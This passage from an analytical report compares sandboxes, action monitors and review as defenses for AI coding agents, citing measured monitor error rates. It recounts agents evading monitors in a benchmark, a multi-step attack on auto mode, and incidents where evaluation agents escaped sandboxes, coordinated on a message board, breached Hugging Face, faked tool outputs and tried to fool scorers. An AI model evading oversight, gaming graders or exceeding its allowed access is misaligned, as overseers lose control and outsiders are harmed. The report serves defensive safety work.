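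Whether a monitor would help depends on where it sits. A boundary monitor, such as Auto-review in Codex, reviews only escalation requests, so it would miss the deletion. An action monitor, such as auto mode's classifier, would normally check the deletion, and by default it blocks commands that irreversibly destroy files from before the session. But the trash also predated the session, so the monitor would need information about which file had no other copy. The filename might suggest that the file held credentials, but not that it was the last backup.

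Harmful code inside the workspace gets past even more of the defenses. File limits must allow the edit, and neither a boundary monitor nor auto mode reviews it. When the agent commits or pushes, auto mode blocks changes that would send secrets out of the repository when the code runs, such as a build configuration that passes a key to a new destination. An ordinary-looking bug that corrupts customer data would probably match no rule, so finding it takes testing or code review.

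Credentials can also leak during legitimate use. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark that generates scenarios to provoke overeager behavior, includes a harmless data-migration task in which all four pairings of agent and model leaked production credentials instead of referring to them only through environment variables. Hiding the credentials completely could have made the migration impossible, but a broker that supplied them from outside the sandbox might have worked. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the benchmark's tasks, which, unlike ordinary work, are designed to provoke this behavior.

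The harness also affects how often an agent oversteps. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. The lowest rates were in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Switching models within one harness changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. Dangerous actions therefore depend not only on the model's intentions but also on whether the software around it encourages it to stop and ask.

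### When the user asks for the harm

A monitor that checks for the user's consent can miss an attack when someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

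A monitor can in principle block this attack by judging the action's effect and ignoring consent, since auto mode's hard denial of data exfiltration applies whatever the user has said. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic hold in this situation, because the instruction came from the user and gave a classifier nothing unusual to detect. That now seems slightly too strong. A monitor could still misjudge a disguised transfer, whereas a sandbox that hides the credentials file keeps the agent from sending it even if neither the agent nor a monitor recognizes the trick.

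Hard limits similarly miss attacks that use the attacker's own account on a permitted service. To catch these, the network proxy would have to check whose account a request uses as well as where it is going.

### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose an agent changes the address a project pushes to, and later makes an ordinary push. A monitor that checks each command separately may miss this, because the push looks routine even though the code now goes somewhere else. Anthropic blocks changes to the push address unless the user named the new one. An egress limit would also stop the push if the new address was on a forbidden server, regardless of how many steps led up to it.

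The classifier may also be unable to tell what a command will affect, for example when an agent tries to delete everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable. Auto mode blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it. Like the rule about push addresses, this works because Anthropic anticipated the trick. A series of steps that nobody anticipated is more likely to get through, particularly if most of them are file reads and project edits that skip review.

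A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may detect the plan before the agent takes the last step. Anthropic considers this a complement to monitoring actions, because a model that hides its reasoning can still trigger a rule about its actions. A model that hid its reasoning and made each action look harmless could evade both monitors.

A later review can connect steps that looked harmless separately, but only if the record contains them. For their benchmark, Qu and colleagues had to record shell commands and the agent's built-in tools through separate channels, because file edits and searches made with those tools never pass through the shell. Even a complete record may not reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool output leads an agent to leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

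Strong isolation can also make agents harder to monitor. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, though it says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. A team that adds a virtual machine to contain its agents may have to replace some of the monitoring it already had.

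### How many written rules a hard limit can express

Developers often write security rules for Claude Code in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many of those rules have a matching built-in control that a developer could use without writing code, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting.

Yan collected 481 public files through a GitHub search in August 2026. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". Claude Sonnet 5 then classified 870 of these as security rules and matched 144 of the rules (16.6%) to a built-in control that could enforce them.

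Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 extracts without seeing the model's answers. The sample had equal numbers from the model's three groups (not about security, security without a match, and security with a match), so Yan weighted the results by each group's actual size. Under a strict standard that required a control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of security rules had a match, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The automated estimate was almost four times as high. Under one practitioner's looser reading, the figure was 14.3%, so the choice of standard accounts for most of the difference.

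Two kinds of error pushed the model's estimate up. Only 35% of its claimed matches, about 50 of 144, passed the strict check, partly because it was instructed to count uncertain cases as matches. It also missed about a third of the security rules in the extracts, so the real total was closer to 1,160 than 870. Dividing 50 by 1,160 gives roughly the human estimate.

The rule "do not run rails credentials" has a match because a deny rule can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match because none of the built-in controls reads the contents of a commit. The model often counted a rule as matched when a control could block the command but couldn't check the rule's other conditions. For example, a deny rule can block publishing a package, but it can't allow publishing only when the team is making a release. It also can't let a program read a particular database field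 but not write to it.

These figures apply only to the rules that Yan's program found. A practitioner who read 50 complete files found 95 security rules, of which the program had captured 63. The files also came mostly from new and little-known projects. In a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

The study is a good argument for monitors, because most of what developers want to forbid depends on content, conditions or approval. But it doesn't show that a monitor would enforce the other 95.6%. Auto mode's classifier reads CLAUDE.md but doesn't review ordinary project edits, so it could easily miss code that writes customer data to a log. Custom code, such as a scanner that looks for secrets in each commit, would enforce some rules better.

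The 4.4% figure also understates what hard limits can do, because Yan counted only controls within Claude Code. A rule against changing production data may have no equivalent control there, but a team can make the rule unnecessary by withholding the production credential. In the Replit case, a separate database would have worked where eleven written warnings failed.

The table compares the defenses by type of failure. An "action monitor" judges commands before they run, as auto mode does. A boundary monitor would catch only the cases that require leaving the sandbox.

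| Failure | Hard limits | Action monitor | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting remote branches after a vague request | Yes, if the server or proxy refuses deletions | Yes, if it treats a vague request as lack of consent | Finds the loss, and may allow recovery from another copy |
| Searching for other credentials | Yes, if the sandbox doesn't contain them | Partly, since it may not see file searches | Can prompt someone to cancel an exposed token |
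| Canceling a job on a guess | Protects other people's jobs, but not the user's own | Yes, though it needs the job's owner to approve correct guesses | Finds the error after the job has stopped |
| Publishing a private script | Yes, if the site or the token's permissions exclude it | Yes, if it recognizes the destination as public | Can remove the post, but others may have copied it |
| Skipping a deployment check | Yes, if the deployment service enforces the check | Yes, if the command shows the bypass | Can lead someone to reverse the deployment |
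| Deleting a production database | Yes, if the agent has no production write access | Yes, if it recognizes live data or remembers the user's restriction | Depends on separate backups |
| Destructive push to a permitted repository | Only on protected branches | Yes, if it can tell whose work the push would erase | May recover the commits from another copy |
| Deleting a needed file in the workspace | Only by also blocking wanted deletions | Sometimes, if it can tell that the file matters | Depends on a saved copy |
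| Harmful code in the workspace | No, though limits contain the code while it runs in the sandbox | Rarely, mainly when the agent commits or pushes | Yes, if code review or testing finds it before release |
| Harmful prompt from a deceived user | Yes, if the data or destination is out of reach | Only if its rules override the user's consent | Can limit further damage |
| Harm spread over harmless-looking steps | Yes, if a necessary step crosses a limit | Unreliable, unless a rule covers the pattern | Best placed to connect the steps, if the logs include them |

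## How often monitors make mistakes

A monitor that could recognize the deletion of a production database may still approve it, so people who prioritize hard limits don't want to rely on monitors. People who prioritize monitors reply that many users would otherwise skip permission checks altogether, so catching most dangerous actions is a large improvement. Both arguments depend on the error rates. Published results for auto mode alone range from no successful attacks in 720 attempts to a miss rate of 81%, mainly because the tests differed so much.

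### Anthropic's first measurements

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for auto mode's classifier. It measured false positives on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured false negatives on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
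|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false positives but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted this because the fast stage alone would block about one call in twelve.

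Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from agents that were really trying to help and went too far. It is also the least precise figure, since it is based on 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic thefts is much narrower, about 4% to 7%.

Those intervals account only for chance variation. Somebody noticed each of the 52 actions, so the set may leave out subtler ones that a monitor would also tend to miss. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on a set of real overeager actions, apparently this one, so the results could be better than they would be on new cases. Qu and colleagues add that vendor tests cover a single agent on a closed dataset, so outsiders can't repeat them on other products. The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default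 and has more rules.

Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who carefully review every action.

### Why most blocked actions are harmless

Dangerous actions are rare, so even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most of the actions the classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, though the real rate depends on the agent and the work. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones and have an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

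The ratio of mistaken blocks to dangerous actions depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are assumed to be. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about 4 mistaken blocks for each dangerous action. Under the original assumption, with the fast stage alone, there would be about 850.

It is hard to judge a monitor by how often it blocks something. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Gusto's figure could therefore be about the same even if nearly all the denials were mistakes.

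Forty false alarms for each real danger would be intolerable if a person had to handle them, but in auto mode the agent usually handles them itself, with one retry for each. Anthropic says that ending the session at each false positive would be a serious problem for long tasks. OpenAI also relies on the agent to handle false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its denials.

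Some false positives have worse consequences than a retry. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode. Willison (2026) recounts that in a few test runs, Claude detected a malicious program running and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. A monitor can classify stopping a program as destructive if it hasn't identified the program as malicious.

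Retries also give an agent more chances to get a forbidden action through. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. The agents know about the monitor, and nobody tells them to evade it. Counting the best of three tries, they attempted to evade it in up to 98% of tasks and succeeded in up to 88%. These rates would be much lower in normal use, because ordinary work seldom requires a forbidden operation, but they show that an agent may not choose a safer option when a monitor blocks its task.

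### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI reports Auto-review's recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, missing 9.7% and 0.7%. It caught 96.1% of the recorded attacks in the hard version of MonitoringBench. An attack counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the session, which is easier than catching every dangerous action.

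The prompt injection figure covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Recall fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed the additional cases mainly because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. Some of those misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as dangerous.

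The 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% come from different kinds of test sets, so comparing them doesn't show that Auto-review is the better monitor. OpenAI's overeager actions were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, where overstepping may be harder to tell from reasonable work. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out the uncertainty.

The monitors also review different actions, using different information. Auto-review never receives harmful commands that stay within the sandbox, and auto mode's classifier never receives ordinary project edits, so neither miss rate measures the share of all dangerous actions that the product allows.

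The false positive rates have a similar problem. OpenAI's Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, but its denials made up 0.07% of all the agent's actions, because most actions never reached the reviewer. Anthropic's 0.4% is lower than the first rate and higher than the second, so the comparison depends on which one is used.

All these rates also apply only if the dangerous actions resemble the test cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is neither a guarantee nor a defense against scheming. A scheming model could pick requests that the reviewer is likely to approve, so its success rate could be far higher than 9.7%. They recommend additional methods to address this threat, including monitoring the agent's chain of thought.

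### Apollo's tests before and after hardening

Anthropic also let Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for weaknesses. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic failures and attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic says the three resulting datasets covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats.

Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On this held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

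If the old version had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the hardened version, so that version could also be flagging more harmless actions.

Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The ordinary rate could be higher, since in the March tests the classifier missed real overeager actions three times as often as synthetic data thefts, perhaps because an agent that goes slightly too far looks more reasonable than one that steals data.

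Apollo has commercial interests both in testing monitors and in selling its own. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) announces that the company will run such tests periodically and invites other developers of monitors to get in touch. Apollo also sells a competing monitor, which, according to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless tool calls. Its 7% miss rate is the same as auto mode's, but the rates come from different tests, so the match is little evidence that the two monitors perform equally well.

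### The 720 prompt injections

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against every model, or 720 attempts per model. In each scenario, text planted in a web page or tool result was meant to get the agent to do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data or commit fraud. The table gives Anthropic's published results.

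| Model | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average (permission checks skipped) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (Auto-review) | 19.03% (Full Access) |

The right-hand column matters most for interpreting the zero. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Although the test is good evidence of the models' own resistance, it is very weak evidence of how well auto mode would block an agent that an attacker had redirected.

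In Codex's results, successful attacks fell from 137 with Full Access to 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Full Access also turns off the sandbox, so some of the reduction may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

Wu and colleagues also found that the choice of model can matter more than the monitor. They ran two agents without any approval system on SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request naively causes harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. None of the monitors they added to GLM-5.3-Flash made as large a difference.

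Even for the models, zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't rule out a true success rate as high as about 0.4%, assuming the attempts were independent. But repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. If all ten runs of a scenario tended to end the same way, the limit would be closer to 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. A determined attacker would instead optimize them against the current model with auto mode on. It's unclear whether using Opus 4.7 favored either company. Attacks designed for one Claude model might work better on its successors, or Anthropic might have trained the successors to resist that style of attack.

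The comparison between the two companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both products its own browser tools, so the tests did not include the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

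Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, wrote the day after the announcement that he would like more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with 1,053 human testers. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could handle a malicious package that a project's instructions told the agent to run.

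Rehberger's attack, a series of steps that each looked harmless, appeared less than three weeks later. Its main version succeeded in three of five runs against Opus 5 in auto mode. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but even one success shows that the earlier zero doesn't extend to every attack. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report, explaining that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and isn't a security guarantee, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of network egress. On this point, Anthropic agrees with the people who put hard limits first.

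### Weak evidence of consent

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode's classifier mistook both vague requests and earlier approvals of similar actions for consent. Apollo lists user authorization among the main difficulties for monitors, because a monitor has to obtain informed consent without interrupting tasks that may run for days.

An independent test found that monitoring can perform badly when requests are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts for managing servers and software deployments. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. They then compared 253 actions that changed something with a reference answer about what the user had authorized.

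The classifier reviewed 160 of these actions. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than chance on these tasks.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure because the workload was fundamentally different. They wrote every prompt to be ambiguous and tested auto mode within two weeks of its launch. The errors also fit a later finding by Yang and colleagues that monitors often lacked the fact needed to decide. A better model can't identify a limit that the user never stated, though it could prompt the user for it.

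### Actions outside the monitor's view

The other 93 actions in the test by Ji and colleagues were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Including them raised the overall miss rate to 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Cleanup tasks had the highest miss rate, at 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, which had the same effect and bypassed the classifier.

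The classifier can also miss harm hidden in code that a command runs. On SABER, Wu and colleagues measured harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%.

That is a small safety gain for a considerable loss of work, but the test didn't use Anthropic's normal setup. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Anthropic's classifier model. The run with auto mode also used Claude Code's harness, while the run without approval used the benchmark's own. The figures therefore reflect auto mode's rules and design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

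Wu and colleagues argue that such monitors fail because they can't observe enough, and that making them stricter wouldn't help. They tested this on pairs of tasks that had the same request and command, but only one task in each pair ran a harmful tool. When their monitor read only the command, harm occurred in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks, and the monitor blocked 52.0% of the harmless ones. When it read the full conversation, it blocked more tasks of both kinds, so harm fell to 17.6% but the share of harmless tasks blocked rose to 61.8%.

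With Caper's report from a trial run, harm fell to 7.8% and mistaken blocks to 1.0%. When a model was asked to predict the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the monitor still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The drop in mistaken blocks therefore came from observing the effects. The median review with the report took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it. Wu and colleagues caution that they didn't test attackers who adapt to their system, for instance by delaying the harm until after the trial run.

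Monitors that review whole sessions can have gaps in coverage too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. They had access to the company's code and the monitors' prompts. They focused on how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the system, and they found several new vulnerabilities.

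One flaw METR found in OpenAI's internal monitoring system would have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim. METR's exercise didn't measure how often agents used such gaps, but their existence means that a miss rate based only on the sessions a monitor reads could be too low.

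The exercise covered the system as of July 21, when OpenAI was already changing it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026, describes several layers: probes that examine a model's internal activity, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates suspicious ones, and a further automated investigation before people respond. OpenAI tests these layers with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming.

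### Misleading context

A monitor can also have the relevant information and be misled by it, as OpenAI's red-teamers found with Auto-review. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept that got past both auto mode and Auto-review in their standard configurations.

Context can mislead a monitor even when there is no attacker. Crosley cites an OpenAI report on agents that reached outside systems from an environment that was supposed to block such access. A later review found that the monitor had rated some cases as less serious than they were. It had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get useful information as evidence that the agent hadn't reached the internet.

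Apollo warns developers that giving a monitor more context increases costs, delays and the risk of prompt injection. Caper's report is one compromise because it is short and consists mostly of operating system data, though it can still contain some text that an attacker wrote.

### Can a model judge its own kind?

The classifier in auto mode is a Claude model judging another Claude model, and Codex's reviewer is a second Codex agent. Critics object that such a monitor might favor the agent's actions, share its blind spots, or deliberately cover for it.

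Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI favor their own work. In one experiment, a model wrote code to fix a real software problem and then rated whether the fix was correct. It rated a working fix higher than a failing one about 99% of the time when it rated the code in a new conversation, 92% when the code appeared in its own previous turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response.

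The bias also created a security risk. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve code that carried out a planted instruction. Letting models reason more didn't reliably help.

But just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from the code's place in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually just written it. This suggests that developers can reduce the bias simply by having a separate call to the model judge the action in a fresh context, as Auto mode and Auto-review do. Asking the agent at the end of a session whether its own changes are safe doesn't provide this protection.

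Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples from other sources. A model that judges its own work in the same conversation can do well on such a test but much worse in practice.

Giving a reviewer a fresh context doesn't remove the blind spots it shares with the coding agent. Using another company's model might, but *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives little reason to be confident that it will. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, including code written by each of the ten. The lenient reviewers, which included four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. When a reviewer received a correct and an incorrect version of the same work, it judged both correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

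In the experiment, switching from a lenient model to a strict one mostly replaced incorrect approvals with incorrect rejections. However, the reviewers had limited information, and they judged whether code was correct rather than whether an action was dangerous.

It is harder to test whether a monitor would deliberately cover for an agent, because the test would require a model that schemes. Khullar and colleagues think the bias they found probably has different causes from collusion, though the effect on a monitor's ratings would be similar. OpenAI partly addresses the problem by checking each internal session with several monitors, including older models. An older model may be less likely to collude with a new agent, but it may also be less able to understand what the agent is doing.

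## How sandboxes have failed

A hard limit, such as a network rule, fails if somebody sets it up wrong, if the software that enforces it has a flaw, or if the agent can take over something on the other side of it. People who put hard limits first don't expect a network rule to have an error rate like a monitor's, because enforcing it doesn't involve interpreting what a user meant. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organizations or people.

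These agents had instructions to break into computers, but only into targets set up for the tests. All three testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally keep released models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities. An ordinary coding agent is less likely to attack its sandbox, but that sandbox often depends on the same kinds of parts, such as containers, package services and tools that fetch web pages.

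### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its agents in containers with no direct internet connection. Many tasks require software packages, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet, and the agents downloaded them from there. This kept the agents from contacting public registries directly, but it left Artifactory connected to both the agents and the internet.

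The agents first tried to reach the internet through Artifactory during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI, an agent in early May had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach without the internet. It tried to get access through Artifactory and failed. A few days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

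The table shows what happened to OpenAI's controls from late June. ExploitGym, the evaluation involved, tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the controls and responders did |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory and scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
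| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it became unavailable | A second alert led responders to the compromise. They rebuilt Artifactory, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the known flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board on Artifactory | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 9 | Took control of the virtual machine around a container and tried to connect to the internet from there | Network controls refused the connection, but the agent got around them through another flaw in Artifactory |
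| July 10–13 | Found exposed credentials online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
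| July 20 | | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same incident |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI discovered the link when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after its own breach.

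The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all used the same Artifactory instance, which isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. For the investigation, OpenAI let two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research examine the agents' transcripts and messages over six days.

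Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents were also unusually persistent. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to keep working on hard problems, and agents that could reason for longer joined the board more often.

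OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway to help the group.

The message board made the sandbox much weaker than it would have been against agents working separately. When one agent found a flaw or a credential, hundreds of others could use it within hours. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Hundreds of agents that share what they learn may get past a limit that a single agent is unlikely to get past.

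### What might have stopped the attack

OpenAI has since tested whether some of its other protections would have helped, but it ran these tests already knowing what had happened. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for the results.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents and covered research runs less thoroughly. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach, but only if the team had stopped the runs. In June, on-call staff had received an alert and let the run continue.

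The agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, which makes this result plausible. The record of their actions was less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to return something other than its real output. The cases they noticed were small tests, and the agents were trying to trick the scorer, not a human reader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues. Whichever account is right, a monitor needs a record that the agent can't alter.

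OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its monitor for escalation requests, on some of the agents' recorded runs. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Blocking one step may stop an attack that needs many, so catching most steps could be enough against a single agent. That is less reassuring with hundreds of agents, because only one has to succeed. The agents in the recordings also never received a refusal, so the test can't show what they would have tried after one.

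The software and instructions around the model had the largest effect. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline, which OpenAI measured with the lighter prompts it uses for research. OpenAI calls this result preliminary too, and it describes the harness as Codex's in one part of its report and ChatGPT's in another.

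That suggests the attack was far from inevitable, and that telling a model to stay within bounds can make a great difference. But a small rate can still matter when a company runs many agents. Cutting the number of agents attacking Hugging Face by 99%, from 700, would still have left seven. They might have achieved much less without the others' help, or one of them might have found the same way in.

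OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse would also have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. This matters less because the evaluation consists of writing attacks, so blocking them would have prevented the test. Testers measuring a model's abilities therefore have to rely more on isolation, before they know how capable the model is.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI patched one hole in early July, and the agents found another within days. OpenAI's later changes are meant to keep the agents contained even if one layer fails.

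| Area | During the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Each run had its own container | High-risk or untrusted model code must run in a virtual machine |
| Network | Agents had no direct connection, but could reach services that did | High-risk runs may not reach the internet even indirectly, apart from a cached service for specific needs. Two independent sets of controls enforce this |
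| Shared services | Agents from many runs used the same Artifactory | OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment, and is isolating, restricting or replacing other supporting services |
| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors mainly covered internal coding | OpenAI extended them to training and evaluation runs of frontier models, and is adding sensors on host machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them |
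| Response | On-call staff could let a suspicious run continue | Severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity |

OpenAI is still building tools that can halt every run of a given type at once and a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond. It is also using its own models to search its research environments for weaknesses and expanding the training that discourages models from cheating or going beyond their task.

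The new network rule corrects the main mistake in the old design, which treated an agent as offline because it had no connection of its own. The 30-minute rule matters about as much, because it makes stopping the default. Even with these layers, OpenAI says that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

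### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open, so the agents could get online without having to escape. Neither company noticed. In the prompt, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and was asked to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, but it wasn't told which systems were off limits.

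The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real, but didn't stop for that reason.
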